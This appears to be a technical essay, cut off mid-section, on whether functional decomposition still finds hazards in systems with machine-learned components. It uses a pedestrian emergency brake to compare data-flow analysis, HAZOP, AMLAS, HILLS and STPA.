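# Functional decomposition in the hazard analysis of machine-learning systems

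## Hazards, functions and learned components

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people work out, before a machine goes into service, how it could do harm. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it as the first of eight steps in a functional safety assessment. The later steps are risk assessment, safeguards, safety requirements, design, testing, maintenance and certification. They all depend on the list of hazards from the first step, so a hazard missing from that list usually gets neither a safeguard nor a test.

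Engineers have mostly identified hazards by functional decomposition. They write down what the whole system must do, split that into functions, split those into smaller ones, and look for what could go wrong in each function and in the data passing between them. They developed this method for machines in which people had written every function as a rule or built it as a mechanism. Cars, aircraft and medical devices now contain functions that a training program derived from examples, and engineers disagree about whether the method still finds the hazards.

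A loss is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as a death or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For example, a car's automatic emergency brake for pedestrians applies the brakes when the car is about to hit someone. If it brakes hard when it doesn't need to, nobody is hurt on an empty road, but the same braking can kill if a lorry is ten metres behind. Engineers can control the braking but not the lorry, so they treat the needless braking as the hazard and the deaths in the crash as the loss.

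Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built and documented such a brake, called SMIRK, which runs only in a driving simulator, on country roads. Their hazard workshop produced two categories of hazard. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it can brake when it should not, which they call ghost braking. They rated the missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas the driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking. A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but causes more ghost braking, so the top safety requirement is that SMIRK brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

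A component is any part that carries out a function, whether a radar, a program or a person. An interface is any point where one function, component or person passes data, commands or responsibility to another. The cable from the camera to the computer is an interface, and so is the moment when a driver who trusts the brake stops looking at the road. An emergent hazard arises from how components interact, and can arise even when each one meets its own requirements. A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

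### Structured analysis

Structured analysis, the best-known method of functional decomposition, grew out of frustration with written specifications. DeMarco (2002), in *Structured Analysis*, recalled working on a telephone switch at Bell Laboratories in the 1960s from long narrative specifications that he and his colleagues found almost impossible to use. They turned to a giant diagram from Erna Hoover's simulation group, which one colleague called "a better spec than the spec". The diagram showed the switch as a network of parts with information flowing between them, and some of the parts were divided into smaller networks.

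Douglas Ross of SofTech came to a similar idea by thinking about blueprints, which he believed software lacked. In *Structured Analysis (SA)*, Ross (1977) required analysts to express any subject in "six or fewer pieces", then break each piece down in the same way until further detail adds nothing. The pieces may not overlap, and together they must cover everything relevant to the model's single purpose and viewpoint. People had urged him to justify the number six from psychology, but he refused and wrote that it was simply the right number. Each piece is a box whose four sides are for inputs, outputs, the controls that constrain the work, and the mechanism that performs it. DeMarco encountered Ross's method in 1974 and drew on it for the seminars, and then the 1978 book, that spread the data-flow diagram through the software industry.

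Yourdon's textbook (2006) describes the procedure. The analyst starts with a context diagram, which shows the whole system as one bubble, with arrows connecting it to the people and things outside. The next diagram divides that bubble into the main functions, with an arrow for each flow of data between them. Each function can then be divided in its own diagram, so bubble 2 becomes bubbles 2.1, 2.2 and so on. Yourdon suggests drawing about half a dozen bubbles per page and dividing a bubble no further once the analyst can specify what it does in about a page of text. Large systems take five to eight levels. If every bubble is divided into seven, the fifth level has 16,807 bubbles.

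Two kinds of text accompany the diagrams. A process specification states the rule by which each bottom-level bubble turns its inputs into outputs. A data dictionary defines every flow's meaning, composition, and permitted values and units.

Different people often draw the different levels, and the balancing rule keeps them consistent. Every flow into or out of a bubble must reappear as a flow into or out of the diagram that refines it, and that diagram may have no others. Ross enforces the same rule with a numbering code at the edge of each page, which identifies an arrow as the same one even if its label differs between the parent and child diagrams. If an engineer drawing a lower diagram finds that a function needs another input, the engineer should add that flow to the diagram above, according to the University of Cape Town course text *MSc-IT Study Material*.

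By 2001 DeMarco thought that top-down division was often far too difficult to achieve and less of an advantage than its promoters, himself included, had claimed. Yourdon also advised analysts to start from the outside events that a system must respond to, sketch a rough diagram from those, and then group the bubbles into higher-level ones and split them into lower-level ones. DeMarco still held that a division is better the thinner its interfaces are. If they are thick, the analyst should divide again and look for "the natural seams". He also came to believe that data-flow diagrams suit control systems much better than the business software on which most of his customers used them. An emergency brake is a control system, so it is a fair test of the method.

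### The emergency brake, drawn out

The context diagram shows the brake as one bubble surrounded by five things: the driver, the pedestrian, the following car, the road and the weather. The system receives light and radar echoes from the pedestrian and the road, and pedal and steering movements from the driver. It measures the car's speed from the rotation of the wheels, which the road turns. It applies braking force to the road through the tyres and shows brake lights to the driver behind.

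Weather dims the light, scatters the echoes and wets the road, but it supplies no data. An analyst would therefore have to draw it as something that interferes with what the other arrows represent, and the notation has no symbol for that. The car behind supplies no data either, because all the sensors in this design point forward.

One level down, the bubble opens into six functions.

| Function | Data in | Data out |
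|---|---|---|
| Sense | Light and radar echoes; wheel rotation | Camera images to Detect; radar distances to Track; the car's own speed to Predict |
| Detect (learned) | Camera images | Boxes around likely pedestrians, each with a confidence score, to Track |
| Track | Boxes and scores; radar distances | Position and velocity of each pedestrian, to Predict |
| Predict | Positions and velocities; the car's own speed | Time to collision, to Decide |
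| Decide | Time to collision; the driver's pedal and steering movements | Brake command, to Brake |
| Brake | Brake command | Braking force; brake lights |

Time to collision, in its simplest form, is the distance to the pedestrian divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards someone standing 80 metres ahead has a time to collision of four seconds. SMIRK's learned component must identify a pedestrian once the time to collision falls below this four-second threshold.

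SMIRK, however, orders the functions differently. Its radar first finds and tracks objects, then a conventional program calculates the time to collision, and finally a neural network examines the part of the camera image where the radar found something. Both arrangements are sensible. Systems with the same purpose can be decomposed in different ways, and the choice of decomposition determines which arrows the analyst inspects.

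The six functions balance against the context diagram because each flow at the system's edge also appears in the table. But balancing only checks that flows exist, not that the data means the same thing at both ends of an arrow. Suppose Track reports a pedestrian's distance from the camera, which is behind the windscreen, but the programmer of Predict assumed it was measured from the front bumper. The arrow appears under the same name on every level, so the diagrams still balance. At 20 metres per second, a two-metre gap between camera and bumper would delay braking by a tenth of a second.

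The data dictionary is supposed to prevent this, and a careful one helps, but Yourdon's own examples show its limits. One entry defines a patient's weight in kilograms, with a range of 1 to 200. Another, a page later and for a different system, defines a person's current weight in pounds, with a range of 1 to 400. A range check would accept a value of 150 passed from either system to the other, because 150 is legal under both definitions. The balancing checks between diagram and dictionary confirm that every flow has a definition and every definition has a flow, but they can't detect that one programmer read a definition and the other skipped it. Yourdon recommends leaving these checks to software because they take "very little intelligence or creativity" to apply.

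A flow that is missing on every level also satisfies the balancing rule, so the rule would not prompt anyone to ask whether the brake should receive information about the lorry behind. Ross even advised analysts to leave out inputs that seemed obvious, to keep his activity diagrams readable.

### Four older methods for finding hazards

A balanced set of diagrams describes how a system behaves when it works. *A Reappraisal of Structured Analysis* (Bansler and Bødker, 1993) quotes DeMarco's 1978 book, in which he told analysts to concentrate on regular, main-line processing because error handling seldom has much effect on the philosophy of a system. That advice may suit a payroll system, but hazard analysis needs to concentrate on the errors, and safety engineers developed separate methods for them.

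In functional hazard assessment (FHA), a standard top-down method in aviation, the analyst asks what happens if each function stops, gives a wrong result or acts when it shouldn't, and grades the consequences. For the braking function, the analyst can identify failure to brake for a pedestrian and braking for no reason (ghost braking) as hazards before anyone has chosen a sensor.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail, such as a lens fogging or a connector coming loose, and traces the effects of each failure upward to the whole car. The analyst usually considers one failure at a time.

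Fault tree analysis starts with one bad event, such as "the car reaches the pedestrian without braking", and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone. Given probabilities for the causes, the engineer can calculate the probability of the event. For example, if an AND gate joins two independent failures, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the probability that both occur is one in a million.

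A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts with possible deviations from the intended design. A team identifies them by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part and flow of the design, then works back to possible causes and forward to consequences. For example, "late" on the arrow from Track to Predict could mean that Predict receives a position that was correct half a second ago, when the car was ten metres further back.

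Each of these methods starts from information it does not produce. FHA needs a list of functions, FMEA a list of parts, HAZOP a design with its flows marked, and fault tree analysis a bad event that has already been identified. Much of this information comes from functional decomposition, so a poor decomposition can weaken any of the four.

### Where the learned component differs

Five of the six functions in the brake meet Yourdon's stopping rule, or would after further division. An engineer can write a page on how Decide turns a time to collision and a pedal position into a command, and a colleague can check the program against that page. Nobody can write such a page for Detect, because no known rule short enough for a person to read specifies which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, which is why the engineers trained a network.

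Borg and colleagues specify acceptable error rates for SMIRK's recognition component. For pedestrians on or near the road, it must reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. It may produce at most one false positive per thousand images, and it must locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. In 99% of five-image sequences, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. These requirements are clear and testable, but unlike a process specification, they limit how often the component may be wrong without specifying when. They apply only to objects that the radar has already detected and that are less than four seconds from collision, so a pedestrian the radar misses does not count as a failure under any of them.

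The component's output for any particular image depends on its training data. The National Academies treat the data as the specification, one that is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input lying between two training examples should get a response between their labels. This assumption can fail without any visible fault. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A data-flow diagram of that system would not reveal the problem, because it would show only an image going in and the name of an animal coming out.

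Training data also determines what the words on the arrows mean. People prepare it by drawing a box around each object in an image and labelling it. If the labellers for Detect boxed only people who were on their feet, then "pedestrian" on the arrow to Track means an upright person and excludes a child sitting on the kerb, regardless of the definition in the data dictionary. Mismatched meanings are an old problem, but this kind is harder to find because no line of code contains the mistake.

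Borg and colleagues supplement their network with a function, which they call a safety cage, to reject images unlike anything in the training data. This is a reasonable precaution, but the National Academies warn that novelty detectors also make errors. A network learns to represent only the features its training task requires, so a detector can miss a new kind of object that differs in some other way.

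Engineers have responded to this in three ways. Some keep the established order, dividing the system from its context down to functions and data, and treat the learned component as one more function with an unusually loose specification. Others analyse control relations instead of parts, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in commands and feedback. A third group treats each learned component as an indivisible unit to be tested and restrained from outside. Under end-to-end learning, where a single model goes from raw input to final action, that unit can be almost the entire system.

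## The case for working from system context down to functions and data

Engineers who analyse learned components in the established top-down order assume that complex systems have parts, and that these parts affect one another much less than the pieces inside each part do. If so, an analyst can study one part at a time and lose little. Herbert Simon, a professor of administration at Carnegie Institute of Technology, worked out this idea fifteen years before Ross published his box diagrams.

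### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) used a building as his example. Its outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at very different temperatures. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

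The rate r(i, j) is the heat that flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per unit time for each degree of difference between them. It is zero for cubicles with no common wall, large for neighbours in the same room, and small for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall. If a table of these rates lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is below a small bound ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so an observer of the long-run behaviour needs just one thermometer per room.

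In the emergency brake, Detect reduces a SMIRK image of 360,960 pixels to the few boxes and scores that Track needs. This is the kind of thin interface DeMarco recommended, and it gives the analyst a short list of things to check. But it doesn't make the functions independent. Simon's condition concerns how strongly parts affect each other, not how many numbers pass between them, and one missing box can decide whether the car brakes.

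Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought such systems were common in the real world because of how complex things form. He illustrated this with two watchmakers. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and both often stop to answer the phone. Tempus assembles all the parts in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on, so he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora.

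Car makers also assemble products from units that suppliers have finished and tested, so this reasoning applies fairly directly to an emergency brake. It gives much less reason to expect stable units inside a trained network, because training usually adjusts all the weights together.

### Choosing where to divide

Even if a system has good dividing points, someone has to find them. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program that indexes a text by every word in every line. One followed the order of processing, with steps to read, shift, sort and print the lines. In the other, each module contained a design decision that the rest of the program did not need to know, such as how the computer stores the lines.

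Parnas then considered possible later changes. To pack characters into memory differently, programmers would have to change every module in the version that followed the processing order, but only one in the other version. He called the criterion behind the other version information hiding, and he concluded that programmers should not define modules by the order of processing.

This is awkward for the emergency brake, because its six functions follow the order of processing exactly. But hazard analysts need that order because delays build up along it, while programmers need modules they can change separately. Parnas pointed out that his two versions could be identical once assembled into a running program, so a team can keep both divisions of the same brake.

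Information hiding can also remove some interface errors. The two-metre mistake about the gap between camera and bumper was possible because the programmers of both Track and Predict needed to know where Track measured from. If Track always reports distances from the bumper, and only its own programmers deal with the camera's position, the mistake can occur only in Track, so that is the only place to look for it.

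By the same principle, engineers would hide the neural network inside Detect so that they could retrain it without changing the rest of the system. This works only if the interface includes limits on Detect's errors. A retrained network produces the same kind of boxes but makes different mistakes, and engineers may have tuned Track to cope with the old ones.

### A hazard assessment of the brake

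A functional hazard assessment can treat the whole brake as one function and derive a requirement from each way that function could fail. In the table, the grades for missed pedestrians and ghost braking come from Borg and colleagues, and the others are illustrative.

| Failure condition | Effect | Severity | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No braking, and no warning to the driver | The car hits the pedestrian at full speed unless the driver reacts | Very high | Detect pedestrians early enough to stop |
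| Braking is late or too weak | The car hits the pedestrian at a lower speed | High | Limit the total delay; guarantee a minimum deceleration |
| Braking with no pedestrian ahead (ghost braking) | A vehicle behind may hit the car | High | Limit false detections |
| Braking continues after the pedestrian has gone | The car stands still in moving traffic | Medium | Release the brakes within a stated time |
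| The brake is out of service, and the driver knows | The driver has to brake unaided | Low | Detect internal faults and warn the driver |

"Early enough to stop" is too vague to test, so the next step is to turn it into a distance.

### From stopping distance to the detector

A car's stopping distance is v × t + v² / 2a, where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres per second. With a deceleration of 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, braking takes 13.8 metres. A delay of half a second adds 6.9 metres. The brake therefore has to detect the pedestrian by the time the car is about 21 metres away.

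If detection comes even one metre too late, the car hits the pedestrian at 13 km/h. If it comes five metres too late, the impact speed is about 30 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the car needs 31 metres to stop instead of 21. The analyst therefore has to choose a value for the weather's effect on braking, although the context diagram had no arrow for weather.

Engineers can also divide the half-second delay among the functions. Suppose the brake takes ten images a second, as SMIRK does. The engineers might allow 0.1 seconds for capturing an image and running Detect, 0.2 for two more images so that Track can confirm the detection, 0.05 for Predict and Decide, and 0.15 for pressure to build in the brakes. Each allowance becomes a requirement on a particular function. If a supplier then offers a cheaper brake pump that takes 0.25 seconds, the engineers know they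 must save 0.1 seconds elsewhere or detect pedestrians 1.4 metres sooner.

Each missed image also adds a delay of a tenth of a second. At the 7% miss rate that SMIRK's requirements allow, the detector would find the same pedestrian in three images in a row only about 80% of the time. This assumes that its errors are independent, which they often aren't. A careful engineer would therefore require detection to begin well before 21 metres. Starting at 30 metres leaves time for six extra images.

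The same distances lead to requirements on the data. If SMIRK's camera sits two metres behind the bumper, an adult 1.7 metres tall who is 21 metres from the car appears about 66 pixels high, and a child 1.1 metres tall at the same distance about 43. The training images therefore need plenty of pedestrians who appear this small, including some in rain and some partly hidden behind other objects.

The test images need them too, and should show people the network has not seen in training. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 simulated scenes with eight pedestrian figures. They trained the network on only three of the figures and used the only child figure solely in the final verification data.

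### Pedestrians at a British crossing

A group from Bosch and the University of York carried out a similar derivation and then checked a trained network and its data against the result. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, considered a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing in the UK in daylight. Their starting point was that the car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, which applies whether or not the car contains any machine learning. From this they derived requirements for the object detector:

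- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians who are on it or within a metre of it.
- It must not miss anyone in more than one of five successive images.
- It must locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres.
- It must do this in all the conditions the car is designed for, and despite specified faults in other components.

They justified the 50 metres by assuming that a car on a damp road can comfortably slow by 20 km/h every second, and so needs about 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. Those figures give 25 metres, because the car stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h. It would travel 50 metres in that time if it didn't brake. The mistake is on the safe side, and a reader can find it quickly because the reasoning is written next to the requirement.

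Another number meant something different when a second team used it. Gauerhof and colleagues accepted one miss in five images because their camera takes 30 images a second and the next component ignores a change that lasts for a single image. Borg and colleagues adapted the requirement for SMIRK, which processes ten images a second, so one missed image leaves a gap three times as long.

Gauerhof and colleagues then wrote 14 requirements for the data, under the headings relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Several of these follow from particular detector requirements. For example, because of the 50-centimetre limit, they required every hand-drawn box to contain the whole pedestrian. If labellers cut off an outstretched arm, a network could match the label and still be wrong about where the person is. Another requirement limits each box to 10% more than the minimum size in any dimension,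 so that labellers don't draw huge boxes to be safe. Because the detector had to cope with component faults, the data also had to include images such as those from a scratched lens.

The group then trained a network on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, and compared the collection with their list. The camera's resolution and position were acceptable, but the videos showed no British crossings, no fog, nobody running, nobody with an umbrella and no people with disabilities. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The group also could not find out how anyone had checked the bounding boxes.

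The network often missed distant pedestrians. Gauerhof and colleagues measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over a range of detector settings, from few false alarms to many. The rate was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels high, 8% for those between 100 and 200 pixels, and 47% for those between 50 and 75. With SMIRK's camera, the adult at 21 metres would fall in the group with the 47% miss rate, and the child would be too small to be included in the evaluation. The cameras differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that detection can be poor at the distance that matters most for stopping.

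The group concluded that a public dataset like JAAD was insufficient for their purpose. Writing requirements gave them a specific list of images to collect, though it did not make the network safer. They could not test the limit of one miss in five images because they had no complete processing pipeline to run the network in.

### AMLAS

Researchers at York developed this approach into a general method called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) described the method with a worked example. AMLAS aims to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system,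 its machine-learning requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

The worked example is a detector for stop signs. The engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss per thousand miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They use the number of signs it will pass to work out an acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera takes many images of each sign, so they can also set a limit per image. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of images, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of images, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

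They translate all three into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This standard score combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit. The detector must reach 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These levels allow 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. After training, the engineers repeat the verification on the car's own computer, because a compressed version of the network may perform worse than the original.

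The step to a single score is the least convincing part of the example. Different mixtures of missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes can give the same mean average precision, so a score of 0.90 doesn't by itself guarantee any of the three original requirements. Paterson and colleagues agree that engineers must demonstrate the connection, but their example doesn't do so. The limit on false signs also depends heavily on the next component. At 30 images a second, a detector that reported false signs in just under 1% of images would produce one about every three seconds, and the car would be undrivable unless a later component filtered them out.

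SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, and its documents include a matrix linking 12 requirements for the recognition component to 19 requirements for the data. Readers can use the matrix to find gaps. For example, Borg and colleagues mark the requirement on misses within five successive images as unrelated to the data, although that requirement matters most to a component that tracks pedestrians over time.

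The documents also make it easy to trace an omission from one level to the next. Borg and colleagues require the component to recognise people in any upright pose, and the data to show upright people from every angle. Neither requirement covers someone who has fallen in the road. The links between the requirements are complete, but they will not help an engineer find a case that he or she never considered.

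AMLAS begins with safety requirements from an earlier hazard analysis, and its safety argument depends on the explicit assumption that this analysis identified them correctly. That assumption can be wrong. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer diagnosis system whose deployment revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design. The hazard was that the system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the map the doctor received with the classification. The team had to reconsider the original hazard analysis.

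Other teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. This is good evidence that engineers can carry out the process in different fields, but not that they find more hazards than they would with another method, since AMLAS leaves most hazard identification to someone else.

### HILLS

HILLS adapts HAZOP to identify hazards in systems with learned components. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) argue that an ordinary HAZOP of such a system would be too complicated and would overlook mistakes made during training. They therefore divide the analysis into three levels and carry out a HAZOP at each.

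Their example is an underwater robot that has to find a dock and steer into it. Its cameras feed images to YOLO, a widely used object detector, and a planner uses the detected position to choose a path. The published analysis covers only perception, which the team divides into 11 nodes, applying guide words to each.

The three nodes at the system level are the user, the hardware and data transmission. Applying the guide word "no" to the flow from camera to classifier gives "no action": the robot does nothing while the current pushes it off course. The cause is a temporary loss of camera data. The proposed safeguards include a second guidance system that uses sound, and a rule to keep a maximum safe distance when the robot is uncertain of its position.

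The machine-learning lifecycle level covers how people build and install the network. Its nodes are data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of training settings, deployment and localisation. For example, the guide word "wrong" applied to labelling identifies incorrect labels, which lead to low prediction accuracy. Checking the labels is a possible safeguard. Qi and colleagues call a problem at this level a latent hazard because it can cause harm only once the network is controlling a machine.

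The inner level covers the network itself. In a network of up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger one, such as YOLO, the analyst groups layers into blocks for feature extraction and object detection. "Wrong extracting" can mean that a badly configured pooling layer, which condenses the image, has discarded details that later layers need. In the emergency brake, this could remove the 43-pixel child from the data.

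Some guide words needed new meanings. "Less", for example, originally referred to things like too little water in a pipe. Qi and colleagues redefined three guide words and added five. The table gives their meanings with examples for the emergency brake.

| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Example for the emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | An incomplete structure, definition or setting | The labelling rules don't mention wheelchair users |
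| Less | Too little data | Very few images of rain |
| More | A large amount of data | Thousands of nearly identical images from one street |
| Wrong | A wrong setting or value | A box around a lamp post |
| Invalid | A value or flow that may conflict with another component | A distance in feet when Predict expects metres |
| Incomplete | An incomplete value | A box with no confidence score |
| Perturbed | Data altered by an attacker | Poisoned training images that teach Detect to ignore a certain jacket |
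| Incapable | Data that nobody can label | A figure too blurred to identify |

These words would help an analyst ask about labelling and training mistakes that do not appear on a data-flow diagram. Qi and colleagues assume that safeguards are easier to add at higher levels, so a team can stop before completing all three levels if it has dealt with every hazard it has found.

The hardest part is connecting the levels. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for guide words that match or have related meanings. For example, "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level share a word, so the team should check whether one causes the other. They acknowledge that this only works in the ideal case, because experts often choose different words for the same problem.

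Searching for identical words can also miss real causes. A wrong label may train a network to overlook the dock, which leaves the planner with no position to steer towards. The search would miss this link because the first deviation is "wrong" and the second is "no". The direction of cause is also unclear. Qi and colleagues write that a deviation at a higher level may be the main reason for a latent hazard lower down, but they added the lower levels because training mistakes cause hazards higher up.

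Qi and colleagues also sketch a way to quantify the connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item has a probability that depends on the items linked to it. Experts would have to supply those probabilities. The paper's own values are illustrative, and Qi and colleagues describe using such a network in practice as an open challenge.

HILLS has produced a plausible list of problems for part of one robot. Qi and colleagues did not have a second team analyse the same robot by another method, and they did not compare their list with failures that later occurred. Nobody can tell from this study how many hazards the three levels add or miss.

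### What engineers gain from the division

The strongest argument for top-down decomposition is traceability. If the car maker raises the brake's maximum speed from 50 to 70 km/h, the stopping distance rises from 21 to 37 metres. Engineers can trace that change to the size of pedestrians in the image, and then to the pictures they need to collect. If testing shows that Detect often misses small children, they can follow the links in the other direction to work out the speeds at which the car is still safe.

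The second claim is that decomposition lets separate groups divide the work. Parnas expected modules to shorten development because the groups could work with little communication. For the brake, one company can build the pump while another trains the network, provided each has a requirement it can test. Learned components seem to need more communication than Parnas expected. Paterson and colleagues consider it essential that safety engineers and machine-learning developers discuss the operating conditions together, because either group may otherwise make assumptions that invalidate the safety case.

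Finally, the division gives analysts a list of interfaces to examine one by one. Six functions could have 30 one-way data connections between them, but the brake's design uses only seven. Applying eight guide words to each connection gives a HAZOP team 56 deviations to discuss. Simon proposed more generally that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description can leave out most possible connections. He called this the "empty world hypothesis."

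The list depends on the assumption that the other 23 connections don't matter, but parts can behave differently in combination. For example, hard braking tilts the front of the car down, and the camera with it. One degree of tilt moves everything in a SMIRK image by about 16 pixels, which can cause errors in any distance estimate based on where a pedestrian's feet appear. Brake therefore affects what Sense receives, although the diagram has no arrow from Brake to Sense.

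## The case for analysing control instead of parts

Engineers who study the emergency brake one function at a time have little reason to ask whether braking disturbs the camera, because Brake and Sense are at opposite ends of the diagram. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, think that decomposition makes such omissions likely. Their *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for the method that looks for hazards in commands and feedback, begins with the question of when it is valid to study parts separately.

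### Four assumptions

Dividing a system works well for some properties. To find the weight of a complicated object, an engineer can weigh the pieces and add up the results, because a piece weighs the same alone as it does inside the object. Leveson and Thomas argue that traditional hazard analysis treats safety in a similar way, and that this is valid only under four assumptions:

1. Each component operates independently.
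2. A component acts the same when examined alone as it does in the whole.
3. Components are not subject to feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
4. Analysts can examine interactions in pairs and then combine the results.

They consider these accurate enough for the electromechanical machines of earlier decades, but not for newer systems. For example, the maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion battery calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system. A fault tree that treated the battery and smoke-system failures as independent would have multiplied two small probabilities, even though one failure caused the other.

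On Washington state's car ferries, a component that worked well alone caused trouble in a larger system. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Every parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and tow trucks had to remove them.

At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, though the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft tips forward slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this movement out, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The fault was in a feedback loop that included the pilot, though stronger pedals might have survived it.

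Leveson and Thomas attribute the change mainly to software, which lets designers build systems with so many interactions that nobody can foresee them all. Software also makes failure probabilities less reliable. Engineers can estimate how often a mechanical part will fail because it wears out more or less at random, but a program does what its programmers wrote, even in situations they did not consider.

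Engineers can measure how often a learned component is wrong and use that rate as a probability in a fault tree, but the errors may not be independent. If Detect misses a child in a dark coat at dusk, it will probably miss the same child in the next image too. A fault tree that treats these misses as independent will give too low a probability of hitting someone.

However, the four assumptions are stricter than decomposition requires. Simon asked only that interactions between parts be weak, and HAZOP teams examine the flows between parts as well as the parts. The assumptions fit a reliability calculation much better than a data-flow diagram. Leveson and Thomas still group HAZOP with fault trees because they think both trace accidents back through chains of events.

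### "Flaps extended"

Their most detailed example, from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration, concerns an interface that engineers had specified. In integrated modular avionics, an aircraft's functions share information, although different manufacturers may build and update them separately. An interface control document records what passes between the functions, including the format, timing and structure of each message and the handling of errors, but not the logic that produces each value. Engineers assume that a change to one function cannot affect the functions that receive its data if this document stays the same.

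Flaps are panels on the trailing edge of the wing that pilots extend for take-off and landing, using a lever that clicks into numbered notches. The flap controller sends other functions a yes-or-no signal called "flaps extended". Without a further definition, "yes" could mean any of four things:

- Both flap surfaces have reached notch 1 or beyond.
- Both flap surfaces have left the "up" position.
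- The lever is in notch 1 or beyond.
- The lever has left the "up" notch.

Once the flaps start to move, they leave the "up" position almost immediately, but they can take five to ten seconds to reach notch 1. If the hydraulics fail, the lever can be in notch 1 while the flaps have not moved at all.

Suppose engineers find a problem with the flap alert late in development and fix it by computing the signal from the lever instead of the surfaces. The signal keeps its name and format, so the interface document stays the same and nobody tells the teams whose functions use it. One of those functions might warn the crew if they try to take off with the flaps up. After a hydraulic failure that leaves the flaps up, it would not warn them, because the lever is in the right place.

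Bartley and Lingberg conclude that the flap engineers cannot judge the effect of such a change by themselves. Only the designers of the receiving functions know what those functions use the signal for, so the review has to cross functional boundaries.

Retraining a network can cause the same problem. Suppose the labellers of a new set of training images also label cyclists as pedestrians. After retraining, Detect still sends Track boxes labelled "pedestrian" in the same format, but some of them now contain cyclists. If Track's programmers assumed that pedestrians never exceed 15 km/h, Track may discard a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h as a measurement error.

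A defender of decomposition could reasonably reply that the avionics engineers did it badly, but doing it well would have solved only part of the problem. Yourdon's data dictionary requires a meaning for every flow. If the entry for "flaps extended" had defined it by the position of the surfaces, the engineers would have had to update the entry when the logic changed. They would still have had to find out which receivers depended on the old meaning.

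Leveson and Thomas assert that STPA can explain and solve the problem, but they do not work through the solution. An analyst would presumably start from the take-off warning and ask what information about the flaps the warning function needs, and whether the signal provides it. The answer would record what the receiver uses the signal for, which is missing from the interface document.

### Losses and hazards of the emergency brake

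The first of STPA's four steps is to decide which losses the analysis should prevent. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists four for a car: death or serious injury, damage to the car or to things outside it, a failed journey and a dissatisfied customer. An analysis of the emergency brake needs only the first two, which analysts would number L-1 and L-2.

Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas require each one to describe a state of the whole system, so "brake failure" and "distracted driver" do not qualify. Those are causes, and an analyst who starts from particular causes can easily overlook others. They also advise against the word "unsafe", which makes the definition circular, and against listing more than about seven to ten hazards. Two will do here:

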